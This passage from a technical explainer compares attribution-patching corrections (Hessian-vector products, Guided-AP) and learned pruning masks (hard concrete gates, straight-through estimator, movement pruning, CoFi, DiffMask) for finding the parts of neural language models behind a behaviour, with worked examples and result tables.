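The first part is the attribution patching estimate. The second uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to this node's activation. The third is a remainder that depends on $L$, a bound on how fast the curvature changes along the path. The correction adds the second part to the first.

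Optimal Brain Damage kept only the second part, because training brings the average loss to a minimum, where its gradient is zero. Zhang and Wang's metric, the log probability of the right word on a single prompt, is not at a minimum at the clean activation, so they need both parts. They also use a node's whole Hessian, whereas Optimal Brain Damage used only the diagonal. For an attention head, this includes interactions among the numbers in the head's output vector, but not interactions with other heads.

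The Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$ can be found without computing $H$ itself. The dot product of the gradient and the fixed vector $\delta$ is a single number, and a second backward pass through that number gives $H\delta$. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimate took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

The correction can fail when $\delta$ is large, so Zhang and Wang also divide the change into $K$ equal steps and correct each one:

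$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta.$$

This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. The softmax example shows why several steps can be necessary:

| Method | Estimated change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Slope at the clean value | −0.020 |
| One-step HVP | −0.098 |
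| Average of five slopes | −0.779 |
| Five-step HVP | −0.920 |
| Exact | −0.878 |

The curve is so flat at the clean value that its second derivative is also almost zero. The one-step correction therefore recovers little of the missing effect.

The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. IG here is computed at ten points, one head at a time.

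| Model and task | AtP | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
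| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |

On IOI, five steps nearly remove the error in GPT-2 small and Llama, but a single step more than doubles the error in Pythia-410M. Pythia-410M's activations change so much along the path that a quadratic curve fitted at one end overshoots at the other.

Factual recall is harder to explain. Using five steps instead of one should make the bound on the remainder 25 times smaller, but the error in Llama falls only from 50.50% to 48.69%. On the three smaller models tested on this task, five-step HVP and IG agree to within about half a percentage point. The two methods approximate the same integral in different ways, so they would be unlikely to agree this closely if both were still far from it. The remaining error therefore probably comes from a difference between what these methods estimate and what the exact patch measured,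 not from curvature.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag untrustworthy estimates. Their reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}.$$

A value near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a value near 1 suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate. The repeated-name head in GPT-2 small that attribution patching ranked 27th had a score of 1.32. The correction moved it up to 12th, but its true rank is 7th. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. This caught 89% of the estimates with relative errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

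Zhang and Wang recommend computing the score for every node and correcting only the flagged ones. This saves no computation for a one-step correction, because computing $\tilde R$ already requires computing the correction. The score is more useful for deciding which nodes to correct with several steps or an exact patch.

Their claim that the method takes little compute is also questionable. They describe getting every node's correction from one product of the full Hessian with all the changes at once. But that product adds each node's interactions with every other node to the node's own curvature, and the formula includes only the node's own curvature. These interactions can be large. Zhang and colleagues found that for the median head of Qwen3-8B on IOI, the combined size of the interactions was 77 times the head's own curvature. Computing the correction as defined takes a separate product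 for each node.

### Nearby and distant causes of error

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network's response after the patched node, whereas AtP*'s largest improvement on attention nodes came from a local correction, recomputing the attention weights. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups tested different nodes.

The local repair applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax. Zhang and Wang tested the outputs of heads, which come after the softmax. Patching a head's output doesn't change its attention weights, so any error in the estimate must arise later in the network, and recomputing the weights cannot fix it.

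They did compare their correction with AtP* on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M:

| Method | Error on head outputs (%) | Error on neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | 4.4 | 35.2 |
| AtP* | 2.9 | 33.8 |
| GIM | 2.6 | 31.4 |
| One-step HVP | 1.0 | 11.7 |

However, they wrote their own version of AtP*, which they describe as approximating the softmax linearly instead of computing it exactly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original method, and it doesn't include queries or keys.

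In Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching had a median error of 35.4% when they measured neurons before the activation function, but only 6.2% when they measured them after it, as Kramár and colleagues had done. The exact effect of a patch and the rest of the network are the same in both cases, so the activation function must cause most of the error.

Zhang and Wang's main evidence for a distant cause is that the whole network's curvature is much larger than the activation function's and almost uncorrelated with it. This looks convincing until one applies the chain rule. If $z$ is the neuron's input and $a = f(z)$ its activation, then

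$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{da}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term, the local contribution, includes the factor $dM/da$, which measures how strongly the metric depends on the neuron and varies widely between neurons. Zhang and Wang omitted this factor and compared the left-hand side with $f''(z)$ alone. The two could therefore differ greatly in size and be almost uncorrelated, even if everything after the neuron were linear and the second term were zero. The omission may also explain why correcting the estimates with $f''(z)$ produced errors above 750%.

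The evidence supports different corrections for different nodes. When a strongly curved function comes directly after the node, as with queries, keys and the inputs to neurons, computing that function exactly works best. For head outputs, where the error arises later, Hessian-vector products (HVP) or integrated gradients (IG) can help.

### Learning the errors from exact measurements

An exact patch shows both a node's true effect and the error in its estimate. If other nodes have similar errors, a few patches can improve the estimates for unpatched nodes. Zhang and colleagues proposed Guided-AP, which is based on this idea, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*.

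On a single prompt, the method spends a fixed budget of 256 exact patches on each MLP layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and patches eight neurons at random from each group. The median error of these 64 neurons becomes the correction $c$. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates. The final value for neuron $i$ is

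$$\hat\Delta_i = \begin{cases} \text{the exact effect}, & \text{if patched},\\ \text{the AtP estimate} + c, & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. Random sampling also matters. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the total error on IOI was almost twice as high as with no shift.

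They compared the method with others on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The HVP and IG rows correct the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. Errors are percentages of the total exact effect, and times are seconds per layer.

| Method | IOI: error | IOI: time | Factual recall: error | Factual recall: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | 1.474 | 0.29 | 1.828 | 0.28 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.292 | 2.61 | 1.725 | 1.29 |
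| One-step HVP | 1.321 | 18.69 | 1.758 | 18.70 |
| Five-step HVP | 1.313 | 169.23 | 1.757 | 169.15 |
| IG, eight points | 1.313 | 147.10 | 1.757 | 146.56 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952 | 2.69 | 1.230 | 1.30 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 125.24 | 0 | 53.43 |

Correcting 256 neurons with the five-step Hessian-vector product (HVP) method took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly, partly because exact patches can run in batches. In a separate test on attention heads, one HVP run on its own took as long as about 15 exact patches run in batches of 16. The ratio will differ with other hardware and code, but given these times, there is little reason to correct single nodes by HVP or IG instead of patching them.

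Guided-AP has the lowest error of the fast methods, but it hardly helps with finding important neurons. It adds the same number to the estimate for every unpatched neuron, so their order from most negative to most positive stays the same. The shift is more useful for adding up the effects of many neurons, because small errors with the same sign accumulate in a sum.

Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each node from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, then added each measured head's mean error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, although they measured only 13% to 18% of the heads.

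On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues mostly measured heads on prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Where the correction helped, it needed an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to justify the time spent on measurements. For an analysis of 100 prompts, spending the same time on exact patches of the largest estimates was more accurate in every case.

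## How can a network learn which units to switch off?

Gradient scores and their corrections estimate the effect of removing one unit while all the others stay in place. Training a mask instead searches for a set of units that the network can lose together. With a gate $g_i$ on each unit $i$, the goal is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(g_1,\dots,g_n) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad g_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

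The sum counts the open gates, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra loss is acceptable for closing one more. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) applies this penalty to a network's weights, where the number of non-zero weights is called the $L_0$ norm. More common penalties shrink large weights, but the $L_0$ penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every non-zero weight, whatever its size.

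Gradient descent cannot minimise this objective directly. The $n$ gates have $2^n$ discrete settings, so the objective has no gradient with respect to them. Computing each gate by thresholding a trainable number does not help, because the threshold function has zero gradient everywhere except at the jump.

One way out is to make the gates random. If gate $i$ is open with probability $\pi_i$, the average objective changes smoothly with $\pi_i$, and its slope is

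$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}\mid g_i=1]-\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}\mid g_i=0]+\lambda.$$

The first two terms compare the loss with and without unit $i$, averaged over random states of the other gates. Kramár and colleagues estimated the same kind of difference by subsampling. Measuring this difference exactly takes separate forward passes for every unit, and estimating it from random masks alone gives very noisy gradients, so the two standard solutions use backpropagation.

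### Hard concrete gates

Louizos and colleagues replace the on/off gate with a random number between 0 and 1 that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. Each gate has one trainable parameter, $\log\alpha$. At every training step, the method draws a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad \bar s=s\,(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad g=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s)),$$

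where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first formula gives a number strictly between 0 and 1, and a small $\beta$ pushes it towards either end. The second stretches the range so that it runs from $\gamma$, just below 0, to $\zeta$, just above 1. The third clips everything outside 0 to 1. Without the stretch and the clip, a gate could come close to 0 but never reach it.

Louizos and colleagues use $\beta=2/3$, $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\zeta=1.1$. For a gate with $\log\alpha=0$, four draws of $u$ give:

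| $u$ | $s$ | Stretched value $\bar s$ | Gate $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

Since $u$ does not depend on $\log\alpha$, backpropagation can treat it as a fixed input and compute how the loss changes with $\log\alpha$. A clipped gate passes back no gradient from the loss, but a new draw of $u$ at the next step may put the gate's value between the limits.

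The penalty is $\lambda$ times the probability that the gate is not zero, which has a simple formula:

$$P(g\neq0)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

For the gate in the table, the probability of a non-zero value is $\sigma(\tfrac23\ln 11)=\sigma(1.60)\approx0.83$. The gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and partly open in 66%. If training lowers $\log\alpha$ to −3, the probability of a non-zero value falls to 0.20.

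After training, the gate's value is $\sigma(\log\alpha)$, stretched and clipped, with no noise added. With these limits, the gate is fully closed if $\log\alpha$ is below −2.4 and fully open if it is above 2.4. If all the weights of a neuron or feature map share one gate, closing that gate removes the whole unit.

### The straight-through estimator

The other solution keeps the hard threshold and changes only the backward pass. Each gate has a trainable score $S$, and the rules are

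$$\text{forward: } g=\begin{cases}1 & S>0\\ 0 & S\le0\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \text{backward: } \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial S}:=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g}.$$

The backward pass treats the threshold as if its output equaled its input. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named this the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and credited the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Every gate is exactly 0 or 1 during training, but a closed gate still receives a gradient, so the network can switch a unit back on.

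The straight-through gradient is biased because it uses the slope of the loss at the gate's current value, while the true gradient depends on the difference in loss between an open and a closed gate. Suppose the loss as a function of a single gate is $(g-0.6)^2$. The loss is 0.16 with the gate open and 0.36 with it closed, so the gate should stay open. But the slope at $g=1$ is $+0.8$, so gradient descent lowers the gate's score. Bengio and colleagues state that the estimator has the right sign in a network with a single layer of such neurons. That holds if the loss only rises or only falls between 0 and 1, but here it falls and then rises. If the gate is random and open 80% of the time, the average straight-through gradient is $0.8\times0.8-0.2\times1.2=+0.4$, which still has the wrong sign.

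Attribution patching makes the same error when it uses the slope at the clean activation to predict the effect of fully replacing that activation. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows this connection by deriving a version of the straight-through estimator as a linear approximation to the finite difference.

Louizos and colleagues cite this bias as a reason to prefer hard concrete gates. Their gradient is unbiased only for the smoothed objective, which includes partly open gates that the final network won't have. The bias may matter little in practice. When Bengio and colleagues trained gates inside a network that classifies handwritten digits, the straight-through estimator gave a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for an unbiased estimator with noisier gradients. *MuProp* (2015), which introduced another unbiased estimator,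 reports the opposite result on certain tasks.

### Which attention heads survive?

Voita, Talbot and colleagues put hard concrete gates on the attention heads of English-to-Russian translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). They started from trained models with 48 encoder heads, then trained the gates and the encoder's weights together while keeping the decoder fixed. Larger values of $\lambda$ left fewer heads. Nearly every gate ended up almost fully open or closed.

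On WMT, a standard translation dataset, 10 of the 48 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

Voita and colleagues had already identified three roles among the heads that seemed most important before pruning:

- Positional heads give their largest attention weight to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time.
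- Syntactic heads connect words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, clearly more often than a rule that always picks the most common distance between the two.
- A head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, all these roles were still present. With fewer heads, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. This is a problem for interpretation because the encoder's weights kept changing during pruning, so a head may have survived for a role it did not have in the original model.

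In another experiment, Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, including those in the decoder. They also trained networks from random weights with the same numbers of heads as the pruned models.

| Heads left | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.6 | – |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

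A translation model can therefore work with a fifth of its heads, but it learns better if it starts with more. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simplified model of attention. With two modified versions of the softmax, pruning could remove all but about one head per hidden feature in the data.

### The first training step is a gradient score

Suppose that the weights stay fixed and that every gate is an ordinary number starting at 1. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves gate $i$ to

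$$g_i=1-\eta\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g_i}+\lambda\right)=1+\eta\,(\hat\rho_i-\lambda),\qquad \hat\rho_i=-\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g_i}\right|_{g=1}.$$

Here $\hat\rho_i$ is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score, and the loss contributes a term proportional to it to the step. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=1$, the mask value of a unit with a score of 0.02 falls to 0.92, while that of a unit with a score of 0.3 stays at the maximum of 1. Ranking units by their gradients thus amounts to training a mask for one step.

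The match is less exact for hard concrete gates, which are random and so do not all start fully open. Their first step uses slopes computed with partly closed masks and multiplies each one by the slope of its gate with respect to that gate's $\log\alpha$.

In a fully trained network, the average slopes at $g=1$ are close to zero, but mask training can still tell the units apart. The penalty first closes all the gates at about the same rate. Once gate $j$ has closed by an amount $d_j=1-g_j$, the slope of the loss against closing gate $i$ further is approximately

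$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial d_i}\approx\sum_j H_{ij}\,d_j,$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the gates. The terms with $j\neq i$ are interactions between units, the kind of term that Optimal Brain Damage left out. Training takes them into account without ever computing $H$.

### Movement pruning

Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, used the straight-through estimator to prune single weights while fine-tuning BERT on a task. Each weight $W$ has a score $S$. The forward pass keeps only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 10%, and the backward pass updates all the scores. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\alpha_S$, a score that started at zero is

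$$S^{(T)}=-\alpha_S\sum_{t<T}W^{(t)}\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W}\right)^{(t)}.$$

Each term $-W\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial W$ is the first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. Movement pruning adds up these estimates over the whole of fine-tuning, whereas a one-shot score uses a single moment. (For a weight that is currently off, the derivative is the one it would have if it were on.)

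The name comes from the sign of each term, which is positive when gradient descent is moving the weight away from zero. With plain gradient descent in small steps, the sum has a simple value for a weight that stays on throughout:

$$S^{(T)}\approx\frac{\alpha_S}{2\alpha_W}\left[\big(W^{(T)}\big)^2-\big(W^{(0)}\big)^2\right],$$

where $\alpha_W$ is the learning rate of the weights. A weight that grows from 0.1 to 0.3 gets a positive score, and one that shrinks from 1.0 to 0.9 gets a negative score. Pruning by size would keep the second weight and remove the first.

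Sanh and colleagues compared four pruning methods, each leaving 3% of BERT's encoder weights. The soft version of movement pruning keeps every weight whose score exceeds a fixed threshold and adds a penalty that lowers the scores. The question-answering column gives F1, which measures overlap with the right answer, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Question answering (SQuAD) | Inference between sentences (MNLI) | Duplicate questions (QQP) |
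|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned BERT | 88.1 | 84.5 | 91.4 |
| Size of weights | 54.5 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| Hard concrete gates | 73.3 | 75.1 | 86.5 |
| Movement pruning | 76.3 | 76.1 | 85.6 |
| Soft movement pruning | 79.9 | 79.0 | 89.3 |

The advantage holds only for heavy pruning. With more than 70% of the weights left, pruning by size did better than all the learned methods.

Movement pruning keeps the sign of each estimate, whereas Molchanov and Michel use absolute values. The sign is informative here because the model is still learning the task, so the slopes are not yet close to zero. Sanh and colleagues prove that, for a smooth loss and small steps, the loss falls when the mask swaps one weight for another with a higher score. Their proof fails for absolute values, which would also favour weights whose removal lowers the loss.

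### How gates respond to one another

Suppose either of two units can do a job alone, so the loss is 1 if both are off and 0 otherwise. With both on, removing either one doesn't change the loss, so both score zero. Pruning by a one-shot ranking could then remove both, raising the loss to 1.

Now let the units be on independently with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The average objective is

$$(1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_2)+\lambda(\pi_1+\pi_2),$$

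and its slope with respect to $\pi_1$ is $\lambda-(1-\pi_2)$. Take $\lambda=0.15$, $\pi_1=0.9$ and $\pi_2=0.8$. The slope is −0.05 for the first unit and +0.05 for the second, so gradient descent raises $\pi_1$ and lowers $\pi_2$. As the second unit switches off, the pressure to keep the first one on grows. Training ends with one unit on and one off, at a total cost of 0.15, compared with 0.30 for keeping both and 1 for removing both. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ had started the other way round, the second unit would have survived.

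Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, measured how much this kind of training helps. Their method learns a score for each attention head and keeps the $K$ heads with the highest scores, using random noise and a series of softmaxes to make the choice differentiable. In one comparison, they left the model's weights fixed and gave their method about as many gradient computations as Michel's one-shot head score. With 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, accuracy on MNLI was above 70% with learned scores and below 50% with Michel's. In a German-to-English translation model with 24 of 72 heads left, BLEU was above 20 with learned scores and about 0 with Michel's.

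Outdated scores cannot fully explain the gap, because Li and colleagues recomputed Michel's scores as they removed heads. But Michel's score also uses absolute values, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of adjusting the gates jointly.

Training the weights along with the gates improved the pruned models further. BERT then lost only 5.5 percentage points of accuracy with 12 heads left.

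### Choosing a penalty and a schedule

A single gradient ranking shows which units to keep for any number of units, whereas a learned mask needs a new training run for each value of its penalty weight $\lambda$. Li and colleagues found $\lambda$ hard to tune when they reproduced Voita's method on BERT. Raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the remaining heads from 30 to 11, and no value, however small, kept more than 117 of the 144 heads.

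Training also needs a schedule, because removing most of a network at once gives the rest no time to adapt. Movement pruning lowers the share of remaining weights along a cubic curve, quickly at first and then slowly. If the target is to keep 3% of the weights, about 15% are left halfway through the schedule. Li and colleagues instead start with a soft choice of heads and gradually make it all-or-nothing. Without this gradual change, the choice never settled on a fixed set.

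Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022), in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, introduced CoFi, which replaces the fixed penalty weight with a target. They too had found that a fixed $\lambda$ could produce models of very different sizes, depending on the learning rate and schedule. If $\hat s$ is the expected share of weights that the mask removes and $t$ is the target, CoFi adds

$$\lambda_1(\hat s-t)+\lambda_2(\hat s-t)^2$$

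to the loss. Training adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to increase this penalty for as long as the model misses the target.

Movement pruning leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrices, so it hardly speeds up a model on ordinary hardware. CoFi addresses this by putting hard concrete gates on whole layers, attention heads, neurons and dimensions of the residual stream. A weight stays only if every gate that covers it is open. The layer gates matter because training rarely closes the gates on all the heads in a layer individually.

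With 95% of its weights removed, BERT ran 12 times as fast, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.8% to 80.6%. Without the gates on layers and dimensions, it ran only 7 times as fast and reached 78.4%. Training the pruned model to imitate the full one also helped, and without it accuracy was 78.2%. On the larger datasets, CoFi trains for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fine-tunes the pruned model for another 20, which takes up to 20 hours on one GPU.

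Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, extended the method to Llama2-7B. They set separate targets for the numbers of layers, heads, neurons and dimensions, so that every layer of the pruned model has the same shape. At 2.7 billion parameters, their pruned model had a higher perplexity than CoFi's (7.7 against 7.0) but generated more tokens per second (43 against 37).

Training the masks was about five times slower than ordinary training, so they used only 0.4 billion tokens for it, then 50 billion to train the pruned model. In a smaller test with about 5 billion tokens in total, they varied the number used to train the masks. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.6 billion lowered the perplexity right after pruning from 12.99 to 8.04, but lowered the final perplexity only from 7.46 to 7.08. Further training therefore made up for most of the damage from a poorer mask.

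The 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on standard benchmarks. OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a model of similar size trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, averaged 55.7%, and Llama2-7B averaged 64.6%. Because the weights changed throughout, these scores measure how well a smaller model produced with the mask can perform, and are weak evidence of which parts Llama2-7B itself relied on.

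## How are learned masks used to find the parts behind a behaviour?

Interpretability researchers want to know how the original model works, so they freeze its weights and train only the mask. They also replace the general training loss with an objective about one behaviour, usually of the form

$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_g(x)\big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i g_i.$$

Here $p_g$ is the output of the masked model, and $D$ measures how far $p_g$ is from the full model's output on prompts $x$ that show the behaviour. The parts whose gates stay open form the proposed circuit. One can also reverse the search and look for the smallest set of parts whose replacement changes the behaviour.

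$D$ is often the KL divergence. Its gradient is zero at the full model, which rules it out for one-shot gradient scores. This is not a problem when learning masks, because many gates are partly or fully closed during training.

### Why the gates need a joint search

Take $y=\min(1,\,a+b)$ with $a=b=1$, and let a closed gate replace its input with 0. The output is then $\min(1,\,g_a+g_b)$. The loss is the amount by which $y$ falls below 1, plus 0.1 for each open gate.

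| $g_a$ | $g_b$ | Output | Loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As with the two interchangeable units in the previous section, each input scores zero on its own, and only a joint search reliably keeps one of them. The objective does not favour $a$ over $b$, so if the search keeps $a$, $b$ may still play a part in the full model.

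The example also shows why the gates should end up at 0 or 1. With both gates at 0.5, the output is still 1 and the total is 0.1, which ties the best solution in the table. If two ordinary gates start equal, the penalty lowers them together until they stop at 0.5, and a threshold then keeps both or neither. This is less likely with hard concrete gates, which are often exactly 0 or 1 during training, and with straight-through gates, which always are.

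Bhaskar and colleagues found similar ambiguity in GPT-2 small. For each of three tasks, they trained edge masks from 12 random starting points. The 12 circuits for a task reproduced the model about equally well. But when the researchers compared these circuits in pairs, the edges found in both circuits usually made up only 50% to 70% of the edges found in at least one. If the two circuits are the same size, each shares 67% to 82% of its edges with the other.

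### Reversing a prediction with a few neurons

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, looked for the fewest neurons that can reverse a model's choice between two words. They studied an LSTM trained on English Wikipedia, with 1,300 hidden units in two layers. An LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a hidden state from each word to the next.

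In the first task, the model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the intervention should make it prefer the wrong one. The second task uses sentences such as "The economist laughed because", where the intervention should switch the model's preference between "he" and "she". The hidden state $h$ at a given word becomes

$$\hat h = g\odot h+(1-g)\odot b.$$

The replacement values $b$ are neither zeros nor averages, and they do not come from a counterfactual prompt. Training finds them together with the gates, separately for each direction of change. If $d$ is the word that the model originally prefers and $t$ is the alternative, the objective is

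$$\min_{g,\,b}\;\sum_x\frac{p(d\mid x,\hat h)}{p(t\mid x,\hat h)}\qquad\text{with a limit on the number of closed gates.}$$

The intervention succeeds when the ratio falls below 1. Here the closed gates mark the important neurons, so the constraint limits the number of closed gates instead of open ones. De Cao and colleagues used hard concrete gates and added a KL term that keeps the model's predictions at all positions close to the original ones.

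They intervened either at the subject of the sentence alone or at every word before the choice. The table gives the results; accuracy and number of units were measured with the KL term in place.

| Task | Where | Choices reversed (%) | Units replaced | KL without the term | KL with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | Subject | 88.8 | 5.0 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Verb number | Every word | 99.3 | 3.3 | 0.208 | 0.075 |
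| Pronoun | Subject | 95.8 | 5.7 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Pronoun | Every word | 100.0 | 3.3 | 0.104 | 0.075 |

Three to six of the 1,300 units are therefore enough. Exhaustive search could not have found them, because 1,300 units form about 118 billion groups of four. Training took half an hour, compared with 3.6 hours for REINFORCE, an estimator that does not backpropagate through the gates.

De Cao and colleagues conclude that these neurons specialise in their task, because the KL term hardly changed accuracy or the number of units. The evidence for this is good when they intervened only at the subject. But when they intervened at every word to change the verb, the KL divergence was almost three times as high without the term, so the intervention disturbed other predictions unless training discouraged it.

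An earlier study had found two units involved in verb number in the same network by ablating units one at a time. Across 25 runs, the learned mask always selected one of them and selected the other 44% of the time. In every run, it also selected two units that the earlier study had not found. These two may matter only in combination, or zero may have been a poor replacement value for them.

Some of the learned replacement values are −1.00, at the edge of an LSTM hidden unit's range. Such an intervention is good evidence that a unit can control the verb, but weaker evidence that it does so when the network reads ordinary text.

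The learned replacement comes from DiffMask, an earlier method that masks words in the input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask to deal with what the paper calls hindsight bias. As an example, they trained a small network to judge whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the shortest input that gives the same answer keeps only a single 8. But the network is right on nearly every sequence, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s.

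DiffMask decides which words to mask using small classifiers that take the model's hidden states up to a given layer as input. A classifier can therefore drop a word only if those states already indicate that the word is irrelevant. With the hidden layer as input, DiffMask kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the other digits. Hindsight bias is less of a risk for a circuit, because one mask has to work for many prompts, and a part that one prompt doesn't need may be needed for another.

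### Finding a subnetwork for a task

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) investigates what BERT learns about grammar before anyone trains it on a grammatical task. It does not try to reverse predictions. Its lead author, Steven Cao, is easily confused with Nicola De Cao, who led another paper that year.

The usual way to find out is probing, in which one trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's hidden states. If the classifier succeeds, the states contain the information, but a flexible classifier may have learned the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a part of BERT that performs the task once the rest is gone. They called this subnetwork probing. With frozen weights $\phi$ and hard concrete gates, the objective is

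$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_g\big[L\big(f(x;\,\phi\odot g),\,y\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}P(g_i\neq0),$$

where $D$ is a set of labelled sentences and $d$ is the number of gates. Closing a gate sets weights to zero. In the main experiments, one gate covers all the weights of a neuron. The loss $L$ compares the output with human labels, not with the output of the full model, because BERT does not produce grammatical labels. Cao and colleagues therefore also had to train a classification head, the final layer or layers that turn BERT's hidden states into labels.

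As a control, they repeated the training on two damaged versions of BERT. One kept the word embeddings but had random weights everywhere else, and the other was entirely random. They also trained a conventional probe with one hidden layer on the original and both damaged versions. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding grammatical links between words (parsing) and recognising names. The scores are percentage accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for the third.

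| Task | Method | BERT | Random except embeddings | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | Conventional probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing | Conventional probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names | Mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | Conventional probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

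The scores in the first column have to be read against the controls. A mask over random layers reaches 87.53% on parts of speech, mostly because the word itself often determines its part of speech, so BERT's 93.39% is less impressive than it looks. For parsing, the gap is 33 percentage points, which is much better evidence that BERT had learned something about sentence structure.

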